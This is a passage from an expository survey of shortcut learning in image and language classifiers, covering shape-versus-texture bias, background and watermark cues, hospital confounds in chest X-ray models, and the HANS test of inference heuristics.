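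Texture also helps in telling dog breeds apart. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared an ordinary network with a shape-biased one whose filters covered a wider area, retraining only the final layer of each. The shape-biased network did slightly better on sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) and silhouettes (95.0% against 92.9%), but much worse on dog breeds (45.0% against 71.5%). Many breeds have similar outlines, so a network that ignored their coats would lose useful evidence.

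### Can people recognise both cues?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name the shape and the texture in the original conflict pictures. They got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%. They also agreed with each other less about texture than about shape. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape. Some shapes are also hard to make out, such as a keyboard rendered in elephant skin.

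This problem affects the human baseline as well as the networks' scores. The people in the original experiment had a shape bias of 96%, perhaps partly because they could not identify many of the textures.

Kim and colleagues also criticise the shape bias formula for leaving out how often a model recognises either cue. As a result, a model can look better at shape when it has mainly become worse at texture. Hermann and colleagues, for example, trained an AlexNet to predict how far each picture had been rotated, then retrained its final layers to classify objects. Its shape bias was 47.0%, compared with 29.8% for ordinary training. It gave the shape answer for only slightly more pictures than the ordinary model (21.6% against 17.5%), but the texture answer for far fewer (24.3% against 41.2%). The drop in texture answers alone would have raised the shape bias to about 42%.

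A third criticism is about which labels count. Suppose a network's top label for a picture is "rabbit", followed by "cat" and "dog". If the scoring leaves out rabbits, it records the network's answer as "cat". On the original pictures, convolutional networks matched the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% when all their labels counted. When only the restricted set counted, they matched the shape 20% of the time and the texture 30%. Applying the formula to those averages gives a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted set. Restricting the labels is still reasonable, though, because people had only 16 options and choosing among 1,000 is harder.

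Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, uses pictures that each contain only one cue, either shape or texture. People recognise ten of its 20 categories mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and the other ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs. The shape pictures are white contours on black. For the texture pictures, a program cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80.

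The score uses the rank of the correct label among all of the network's possible answers. If *r*<sub>i</sub> is that rank for picture *i* and there are *N* shape pictures, then

shape sensitivity = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> 1/*r*<sub>i</sub>

A network that ranks the correct label first on one picture, second on another and hundredth on a third has a sensitivity of (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Texture sensitivity is calculated the same way from the texture pictures. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. It is still a ratio, but the separate sensitivities show whether a network is good at using both cues or bad at both.

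ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on REFINED-BIAS and 0.77 on the original pictures. These figures measure different things. The cues never compete in REFINED-BIAS, so its figure reflects how well the network recognises each cue alone. It also depends on which categories the designers picked, since harder clocks or easier strawberries would change it. Some of the earlier contrast with people remains. Convolutional networks averaged 46% accuracy on the shape pictures and 63% on the texture pictures, whereas people did better on shape. The networks had many more labels to choose from, so the reversed order matters here more than their lower scores.

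Kim and colleagues also criticise Burgert and colleagues, arguing that the suppression method does not fully account for low-level texture and still relies on ratios. The complaint about ratios seems a bit unfair. Burgert and colleagues divide accuracy after a change by accuracy before it, but they also report the original accuracy, so a network that barely recognised anything would be easy to spot.

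Their main evidence is a comparison of 32 versions of ResNet-50. Some were trained in ways meant to increase the use of shape, including training on pictures with misleading textures. REFINED-BIAS detected a shift towards shape in each of these groups, but a preference score based on Burgert and colleagues' method did not. The group trained on misleading textures had only three networks. The comparison is also a fair test only if the training really increases the use of shape, and visual anagrams give a reason to doubt that it does.

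### Same pieces, different animal

A visual anagram is a picture cut into 16 square pieces that form one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another. Doshi and colleagues made these with an image generator that starts from noise and removes a little at each step. Each time, it estimates how to make the first arrangement look more like a wolf and the second more like an elephant, then combines the two estimates.

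The test has 72 pairs of pictures drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network earns a point only if it names both animals in a pair correctly, which random guessing would do about once in 81 attempts. Because both pictures in a pair are made of the same pieces, a network that only counts local features must give the same answer for both. Ignoring texture, which can raise a network's shape bias, does not raise this score either.

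| Network | What it learned from | Pairs with both animals right |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Labelled pictures | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled pictures | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled pictures | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Pictures alone | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures with captions | 77.8% |

The best of the 86 networks came close to the human score. Joining the pieces in a new order creates new contours at the seams, and a network might have recognised the animals from those. The BagNet is a useful control for this because it should have done better if that were easy.

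ImageNet accuracy did not predict these scores well. The ViT trained on labels and the SigLIP network have similar designs and score 76.4% and 75.0% on ImageNet, yet the ViT solves 17 of the 72 pairs and SigLIP solves 56. Attention lets a network relate distant parts of a picture, but evidently does not guarantee that it will learn to. When Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in DINOv2's middle layers to neighbouring patches, its score dropped sharply. Blocking only attention to neighbouring patches made little difference.

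Burgert and colleagues had suggested that learning from language made CLIP so similar to people. DINOv2's score shows that a network can become good at using the arrangement of parts without captions. Both kinds of network also learn from far larger collections than ImageNet, which could also help explain their success.

Training on stylized pictures greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. The same was true of adversarial training, which uses pictures with tiny changes designed to cause errors. Across all 86 networks, the correlation between shape bias and the anagram score was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

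Kim and colleagues similarly found that adversarial training raised shape bias on the original pictures but not on their own pictures. The two studies differ on the effect of training with stylized pictures, possibly because a contour drawing of a clock still contains recognisable parts, so a network could get better at drawings like these without getting better at the arrangement of the whole. If so, a test that shows no gain from stylized training isn't necessarily a bad test.

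### How much do these studies really disagree?

The original paper and the one by Burgert and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest, partly because they define their terms differently. In the original experiment, "texture" meant whatever style transfer carried over, including short contours and small parts. Burgert and colleagues used it to mean repeating patterns and fine surface detail, and counted small parts as local shape. An elephant's eye surrounded by wrinkles could count as texture in the first study and local shape in the second.

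In a picture 224 pixels across, a three-by-three grid produces pieces about 75 pixels wide, and a six-by-six grid produces pieces about 37 pixels wide. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy with the larger pieces and 28% with the smaller ones. It seems to have relied heavily on structures that fit in a 75-pixel square but not in a 37-pixel one. That is compatible with the original result, the BagNets' success on ImageNet and ResNet-50's failure on most anagrams. In each case, small regions of the picture contribute more to the network's answers than the outline of the whole object does.

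People kept 97% of their accuracy when the nine larger pieces were out of order, so they can manage without the whole outline too. Unlike ResNet-50, they can use the arrangement of the pieces when the pieces alone don't settle the answer, as in the anagrams. This ability is distinct from both preference and reliance, since a person could strongly prefer shape when shape and texture conflict, lose almost no accuracy when the shape is broken up, and still score well on anagrams.

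Preference and reliance also differed in ResNet-50, which usually chose the texture when shape and texture conflicted but kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter reduced the texture in ordinary photographs. It may use texture first and fall back on shape when texture is reduced.

The real disagreement is about surface texture in the narrow sense, such as fur without eyes or ears. Burgert and colleagues conclude that ordinary convolutional networks rely on it less than on local shape, but their filter was too weak to establish that. The original pictures can't establish the opposite, because their textures contain local shape. Convolutional networks don't seem to all have a fixed texture bias, since augmentation and modern training change the results so much. ResNet-50's shape bias of 22% is best treated as a property of one training recipe tested on one set of pictures.

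### Vision-language models and the effect of prompts

A vision-language model usually contains an image network, called its vision encoder, that passes its output to a large language model. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik, Geirhos and colleagues (2024) tested a range of these models on the original conflict pictures. They asked each model to pick the best of 16 options for each picture and, separately, to describe the picture briefly.

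When given the options, the models had shape biases from 52.9% to 73.8%, far above ResNet-50's 22% but well short of the human 96%. Descriptions gave similar results on average, although one model's shape bias fell to 38.2%. CLIP, the encoder in many of these models, had a shape bias of about 60% when it classified the pictures without a language model.

Gavrikov and colleagues compared the shape bias of 11 models with that of each model's own encoder. The models ranged from 9.5 points lower than their encoders to 7.4 points higher, and only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. Most of the preference for shape was already present in the encoder, so the comparison does not support the idea that language makes a model rely on shape.

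Captions or other text may still affect the encoder while it is learning. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift from texture to shape in image networks trained with language as an additional signal. The paper's test used its own conflict pictures, in which objects have the texture of another category. Weaker recognition of texture could again explain the shift, so it would be useful to test the same networks on anagrams.

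Prompts can change the preference after training, within limits. Gavrikov and colleagues told models to identify the shape or the texture, and also had a language model search for wordings that shifted the preference as far as possible. Prompting alone moved shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little effect on how often the answers matched one of the two cues. Instructions to use texture generally had more effect than instructions to use shape. The search optimised its prompts on the test pictures, so they may not work as well on new ones.

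People are not completely flexible either. When the original experimenters told people to ignore the shape, their shape bias fell from 96% to about 70%. The best prompts changed the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, by a similar amount, 23 points.

Newer models follow some instructions of this kind almost perfectly. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families on seven kinds of conflict. Prompts could make the four main models name the object on the left or right of a picture at least 99.8% of the time. None of the seven conflicts was between shape and texture. The closest combined the coarse pattern of light and dark from one picture with the fine detail of another. People went with the coarse pattern 79.5% of the time, while no model did so more than 61.0% without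 special instructions.

Here the best prompts raised the figure only to between 56.5% and 67.5%. The researchers then left two of the models unchanged but gave their vision encoders a few additional inputs optimised to favour the coarse pattern. Both models then chose it about 99% of the time. They could evidently recognise the coarse object, but prompts in ordinary language were a poor way to make them report it.

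Coarse and fine detail are only rough stand-ins for shape and texture, because a sharp outline is itself fine detail. The human result also depends on viewing conditions. People mainly see the coarse pattern when a picture is small or far away, so they might have responded more like the models if the image had been larger.

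## When does a classifier judge the surroundings instead of the object?

Shape and texture are properties of the object, but a picture also has a background, and sometimes a watermark or a hospital's marker. If any of these correlates with the label, a network can use it to classify the picture.

### Swapping real backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) used real photographs to carry out the kind of test imagined in the cow and camel example. They took ImageNet pictures from nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, and separated the objects from their backgrounds to make test sets known as ImageNet-9. Some sets contain only backgrounds. In others, each object has a new background from a picture of either the same class or a random class.

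Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40–50% of the pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. As with any partial-input test, this does not show that a network trained on ordinary pictures uses the background. Part of the score may come from the object, since the patch that replaced it reveals its size. A network trained only on objects against black still classified about 23% of the background pictures correctly, which Xiao and colleagues attributed to this size information.

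The main measure is how much accuracy falls when same-class backgrounds are replaced with random ones. Both sets of images have rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy should come from the background. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the original pictures correctly, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. The full 20-point drop overstates the effect of a misleading background, because about 14 of those points are lost even when the new background suits the class.

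A second ResNet-50, trained only on pictures of the nine classes, lost more accuracy, falling from 89.9% with matching backgrounds to 75.6% with random ones. Xiao and colleagues reasonably describe such networks as more dependent on backgrounds, though its drop was larger because matching backgrounds helped it more. It was hardly any worse than the first network on random backgrounds.

Averages over random backgrounds also hide the worst cases. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network answer with the background's class. One background from an insect picture made a network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. These results come from the worst of many backgrounds, so they don't measure how often such errors happen.

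*How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 more recent networks, including CLIP, on different degrees of mismatch between object and background. Bersch and colleagues erased the objects from 1,137 ImageNet pictures with a program that fills in the gap, checked the results by eye and pasted in objects from 918 classes. Xiao and colleagues had avoided such programs because one might fill a hole in a flower with an insect. To measure the mismatch, Bersch and colleagues compared the weights that ten trained classifiers use for each class, and counted two classes as close if their weights were similar.

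Accuracy fell steadily, by 9 to 19 points in total, as the object's class moved further from the background's original class. CLIP followed the same pattern as the other models. The steady decline depends on the measure of distance, though. The curve had a different shape when the researchers measured distance with WordNet, a database of word meanings.

With the object erased, six representative networks still identified it from the background alone in 13.3% of cases, out of 1,000 possible classes. With the object on a plain background, accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower than on the original pictures. These networks therefore rely mainly on the object but benefit from its usual surroundings. The transformer ViT-B/16 made some of its errors even though many patches matched the right class, and in 98.7% of those cases the right class was among its top five answers. So a network that gives a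 wrong answer on a strange background may still have detected the object.

### Average and worst-group accuracy

The bird example in *Navigating Shortcuts* comes from a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water (oceans and lakes) or land (two kinds of forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. In the test set, half of each kind are on water and half on land.

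This gives four groups of pictures. If *a*<sub>g</sub> is the accuracy on group *g* and *p*<sub>g</sub> is that group's share of the training set, then

average accuracy = Σ<sub>g</sub> *p*<sub>g</sub> *a*<sub>g</sub>

worst-group accuracy = min<sub>g</sub> *a*<sub>g</sub>

A ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The average can hide a failure like this because only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. Getting all 56 wrong would lower average accuracy by just 1.2 points.

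Worst-group accuracy is not a pure measure of background use, however. The 56 pictures are 5% of the waterbirds, so there are only about 1,100 waterbirds in the whole training set, and a network may simply lean towards answering "landbird". It helps to see all four groups. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* reports them for an ordinary image network:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
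| Landbirds | 95.3% | 40.8% |
| Waterbirds | 12.5% | 77.0% |

The wrong background lowers accuracy by 54 points for landbirds and by 64 points, to 12.5%, for waterbirds, so the network clearly uses the background. Waterbirds also score 18 points lower than landbirds when both appear on their usual backgrounds. The 12.5% is weaker evidence of a misleading cue than it would normally be on a two-way choice, because a network that always answered "landbird" would score 0% on the same group without using any cue. Training with language as an additional signal raised the 12.5% only to about 18% or 20%, depending on the method.

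Sagawa and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training on the worst group's error instead of the average error. At first this raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to only 76.9%. The ordinary network already classified all the training pictures correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so there was almost no error left to reduce. A much stronger penalty on large weights stopped the networks from fitting the training set perfectly. With it, worst-group training reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group, while ordinary training reached only 21.3%.

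The 84.6% is a useful control because it shows that most of the birds are recognisable on the wrong background. But the method requires a group label for each training picture, so someone must already have identified the cue.

Good results on Waterbirds may also depend on its particular mix of species. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species in the smallest group. Most of the existing methods it tested then lost worst-group accuracy, one by about 34.7%.

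### The tag on the horse pictures

Backgrounds are an obvious suspect, and researchers can build a test for them in advance. Nobody suspected the copyright tag that gave away horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found it by working backwards from a classifier's answers. Their method divides the classifier's output *f*(*x*) among the parts of the input, so that the shares add up to the output:

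Σ<sub>p</sub> *R*<sub>p</sub> = *f*(*x*)

Here *R*<sub>p</sub> is the share of part *p*. Plotting the shares over the picture gives a heatmap of what contributed to the answer. For some horse pictures, the heatmap highlighted the bottom left corner, where a small line of text named the source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag. The pictures came from the photo site Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the organisers and participants of the competition that used them had missed the tag for years.

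A heatmap can only suggest which cue a classifier uses, so the researchers edited the pictures to check. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the classifier's score for "horse". Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

The classifier used Fisher vectors, a technique that predates deep learning in image recognition. A deep network trained for the same task relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected it. Both models did very well on the ordinary test set, which also contained the tag.

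Most horse pictures had no tag, so the Fisher vector classifier needed other ways of recognising them. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a program to group the classifier's heatmaps by similarity. One group highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted wooden hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide pictures.

The same grouping exposed a shortcut in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they checked its heatmaps by hand. The network accepts only square pictures, so they had padded the others at the edges. The padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as evidence for "aeroplane". Padding the pictures differently strongly affected its answers.

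### A watermark that predicts cardboard boxes

ImageNet has a similar problem. Many training pictures in its "carton" class have a watermark in Chinese across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that none of the carton pictures in the validation set has one, and that ResNet-50 gets only 48% of those right, against 76% overall. Unlike the horse tag, this cue was already lowering the network's accuracy on the ordinary test set, but one poor score among 1,000 classes is easy to overlook.

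ImageNet-W tests whether classifiers use a watermark as a cue for cartons. It adds a transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times, to every validation picture. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4% on this set, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across all the models tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points and accuracy on cartons rose by an average of 26.7.

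The rise on cartons is the better evidence because text across the middle of a picture can lower accuracy just by covering the object, but covering a carton would not make it easier to recognise. ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so mistaking other things for cartons probably explains less than a third of its 26.7-point loss. Some of the rest may come from other classes, since *Mark My Words* (2023) reports that Chinese watermarks affect many ImageNet classes besides "carton".

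Li and colleagues conclude that nearly every modern vision model, including CLIP, relies on the watermark. The evidence for CLIP is weak. Its accuracy on cartons rose by 12 to 16 points, but each class has only 50 validation pictures, so the gain is six to eight pictures, and its average probability for "carton" barely changed.

*SwordBench* (2026) includes a newer version of the test that uses class names as watermarks, such as "church" on a picture of something else. Some of these words significantly lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Those classifiers had been trained on pictures watermarked with the correct class name, so the result shows that they can learn such a cue, but not that they had learned it from ordinary pictures.

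### When removing one cue strengthens another

Li and colleagues also built UrbanCars, a dataset for telling city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each vehicle stands on a city or country background next to a city or country object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each of these two cues matches the vehicle in 95% of the training pictures, so both match in 90.25% and neither does in 0.25%.

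They then trained networks with Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group method, giving it labels for one cue, the other or both. The table shows how many points of accuracy each network lost, compared with pictures in the usual proportions:

| Training | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Corrected for background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
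| Corrected for object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Corrected for both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting for one cue more than doubled the loss from the other because it encouraged the model to rely more on that other cue. For example, if the worst group is city cars on country roads, the object next to the car is still a city object 95% of the time, so relying more on the object is the easiest way to improve on that group.

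Ordinary networks still do poorly on the same test. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 with 98.5% accuracy on the usual mixture lost 61.4 points when both cues were unusual, and scored 20.0% on its worst group. The paper's own method, which uses a hand-made list of cues, scored 94.1% on the worst group.

The evidence for this trade-off on ImageNet is much weaker. Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on pictures with misleading textures. The watermark then raised the model's accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 before retraining, a difference of three pictures. It lowered overall accuracy by 25.9 points, compared with 25.4 before.

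### Which hospital took the X-ray?

In medicine, the surroundings include the hospital. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept X-rays from a group of hospitals in Indiana for testing.

AUC is the probability that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from two sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

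Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%), so about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. A rule could ignore the lungs and rank every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. Given one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, this rule ranks them correctly if the first is from Mount Sinai and the second is from the NIH, which happens 0.91 × 0.80 = 73% of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same place, and chance ordering is right half the time. This gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

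The network could certainly have used such a rule. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Testing each source separately takes the cue away, because every X-ray then comes from the same place:

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
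| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources did about as well in Indiana as within Mount Sinai, and better than within the NIH. So the problem was more that the 0.931 score had never measured how well it recognised pneumonia than that it failed at a new hospital. The Indiana figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 39 cases of pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues confirmed the cause by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both sources had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the two sources it was trained on. When the rate was about ten times higher at one source, the AUC on those two sources went up, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. Only the rates had changed, so the gain must have come from the network telling the sources apart.

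### From a failure to its cause

A test at a new hospital cannot by itself show that a classifier judges the surroundings, because too much changes at once. The network trained only on NIH X-rays did worse at Mount Sinai, but it had seen only one hospital, so it could not have learned that one hospital has more pneumonia than another. The Mount Sinai patients were 16 years older on average, and different software had extracted the diagnoses from the doctors' reports. Either difference could have lowered the score.

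X-ray classifiers for COVID-19 had an even easier shortcut, because developers often took all the positive images from one collection and all the negative ones from another. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out that most published studies took their negative images from children aged one to five. A network could do well on such data by telling children from adults.

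DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced the usual approach to detecting COVID-19 by training networks on 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The networks did very well on held-out X-rays from these collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did much worse on the other collections, even though all the Spanish X-rays came from one region.

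The researchers first ruled out some other explanations. Simpler networks had the same problem, and so did the original networks when the Spanish positives included only X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

They then looked for the cues in two ways. First, they used heatmaps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the picture and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. Second, they trained another kind of network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives and vice versa. It changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it often added or removed the letters too.

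Both methods identify possible shortcuts, and testing them again meant editing one thing at a time. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative X-ray. Letters typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and letters typical of negative images lowered them. To check whether the editing itself caused the change, they also swapped random patches of the same size, which had significantly less effect.

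Researchers can also look for a cue in the data before training a classifier on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each trained to separate positive from negative X-rays by a single property, such as sharpness. They succeeded with sharpness and contrast on COVIDx, a popular public collection, but not on three collections that medical professionals had put together. This method finds cues that a classifier could use, but an editing test is still needed to see whether it does use them.

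Passing a test at a new hospital doesn't rule out a shortcut either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays in both the old and the new collections. If more men than women tested positive in both places, a classifier could use sex as a cue and still do well at the new hospital.

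## Do language models judge an inference by structure or by shared words?

"The judge thanked the actor" and "The actor thanked the judge" contain the same words but describe different events, and a reader can tell who thanked whom only from the sentence structure.

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to find out whether trained models judge an inference by sentence structure or only by shared words. HANS tests three heuristics, which are simple rules that are often right.

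### Three nested rules

Each rule gives a condition for answering "entailed":

| Rule | The hypothesis is | A case it gets right | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up entirely of words from the premise | "The judge was thanked by the actor" → "The actor thanked the judge" | "The actor thanked the judge" → "The judge thanked the actor" |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | "Happy doctors called the lawyer" → "Doctors called the lawyer" | "The doctor behind the artist slept" → "The artist slept" |
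| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "Because the banker ran, the doctor shouted" → "The banker ran" | "If the banker ran, the doctor shouted" → "The banker ran" |

The three rules are nested. A complete grammatical unit is also an unbroken run of words, and an unbroken run contains only words from the premise, so any pair that meets the constituent condition also meets the other two. A pair can meet the other two without meeting the constituent condition. For example, "The artist slept" is an unbroken run in its premise but not a unit, because "the artist" belongs with "behind".

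### Why the rules pay

The models in the study learned from MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), a crowdsourced collection with 392,702 training pairs. McCoy and colleagues counted how many of those pairs support each rule and how many contradict it. The counts for the broader rules include those for the narrower ones.

| Rule | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | How often the rule is right |
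|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Only about a third of all MNLI pairs are entailed, so a rule that is right in 89% of the cases where it applies is very useful. Zhang and Pavlick (2025) repeated the count in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* and got almost the same result. Among the pairs with complete word overlap, they found 2,139 entailments, 172 contradictions and 69 neutral pairs.

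A model may not learn much about structure even from the 261 exceptions. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these with a second shallow rule, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation. That leaves 128 exceptions, or about one training pair in 3,000. In one of these, the premise is "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis is "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

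Complete overlap occurs in only 2,419 training pairs (0.6%), so a model could get every such pair wrong and its score on the ordinary test would barely drop. Training therefore probably doesn't reward the exact rule. A looser version, in which more shared words make entailment more likely, would apply to far more pairs and give the same answers on HANS.

### Thirty templates

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each rule, and the rule gives the right answer for five of them and the wrong answer for the rest. A program generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. In one template for the subsequence rule, the premise has the form "The *noun* near the *noun* *verb*", and the hypothesis consists of the second noun and the verb.

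The pairs that test one rule never meet the condition of a narrower rule. Otherwise, a model that used only the constituent rule would also seem to use the other two.

The researchers kept the test fair by requiring each verb to occur a minimum number of times in MNLI. "The doctor believed the lawyer left" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can only work this out if it has seen "believed" followed by a whole clause.

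MNLI has three labels, "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". HANS has only "entailed" and "not entailed", because the line between contradiction and neutral was often unclear in its sentences. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, but the first statement somewhat suggests otherwise. The researchers took each model's highest-scoring label and counted both "contradiction" and "neutral" as "not entailed".

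Chance accuracy on HANS depends on which set of labels a model guesses from. Choosing at random between the two HANS labels gives 50% on each half of the dataset. A model that chose at random among its own three labels would be right on 33% of the entailed pairs and 67% of the others.

### Near zero where the rules are wrong

The researchers picked three models whose designs might each favour one of the rules. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches up words in the two sentences and has no access to word order. ESIM reads each sentence in sequence. SPINN receives each sentence with a parse tree, a diagram of its grammar, and follows the tree to combine words into phrases. The fourth model was BERT, which was then among the best on MNLI.

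| | MNLI test | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models answered "entailed" almost every time. BERT scored 97% on the half of the dataset where that answer is correct and 12% on the other half, so its average of about 55% over the six columns doesn't reflect random guessing, which would score about 50% on each half.

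Some of DA's errors were unavoidable because the model does not represent word order. For example, "The judge was thanked by the actor" is the premise of two HANS-style pairs, one with the hypothesis "The actor thanked the judge" and one with "The judge thanked the actor". Only the first hypothesis follows from the premise, but both contain the same words, so DA must treat them alike. ESIM does represent word order and could have distinguished them, but it did not.

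BERT's accuracy varied a lot between templates. It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object and on passive sentences with the roles reversed, but 39% on conjunction pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor".

BERT correctly answered "not entailed" for 39% of the conjunctions that did not entail the hypothesis, but some of those answers probably came from a general tendency to answer "not entailed" when the premise contained "and". It also gave that answer for 23% of the conjunctions that did entail the hypothesis, as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" entails "The secretaries saw the actors". The 16-point difference is a better guide than the 39% to how far BERT used the structure.

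The result for words like "if" and "unless" is more impressive. BERT recognised about half the time that "Unless the senators ran, ..." does not entail "The senators ran". It was also right on essentially every matching pair with a word like "because", where the entailment does hold, so it must have used the meaning of those words to some extent. Yet it scored 0% when the hypothesis was the sentence's main clause, which describes what would happen unless the senators ran.

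SPINN scored slightly higher on two of the rules, so McCoy and colleagues suggested that MNLI contains some evidence against the rules and that a model with the right design can use it. SPINN also did worst on the entailed constituent pairs, so part of its small advantage may come from a weaker tendency to answer "entailed". McCoy and colleagues blamed the training data more than the models, partly because other tests had shown that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects.

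### Why the balance of human errors matters

Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI, which might suggest that HANS is too hard. Some HANS templates also resemble sentences known to mislead people. In an earlier experiment, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" then agreed that Jerry had played the violin.

A low score caused by difficulty looks different from one caused by the overlap rule. Suppose a reader applies the rule to a share *h* of the pairs, and on the rest is right with probability *a*, whichever answer is correct. Then

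accuracy on entailed pairs = *h* + (1 − *h*)*a*

accuracy on the other pairs = (1 − *h*)*a*

The difference between the two is *h*. For the crowd workers it was 75% minus 77%, or −2 points. For BERT it was 97% minus 12%, or 85 points. Any other cause of a bias towards answering "entailed" on these sentences would also widen the gap, so *h* is best read as a measure of that bias, not as proof of its cause.

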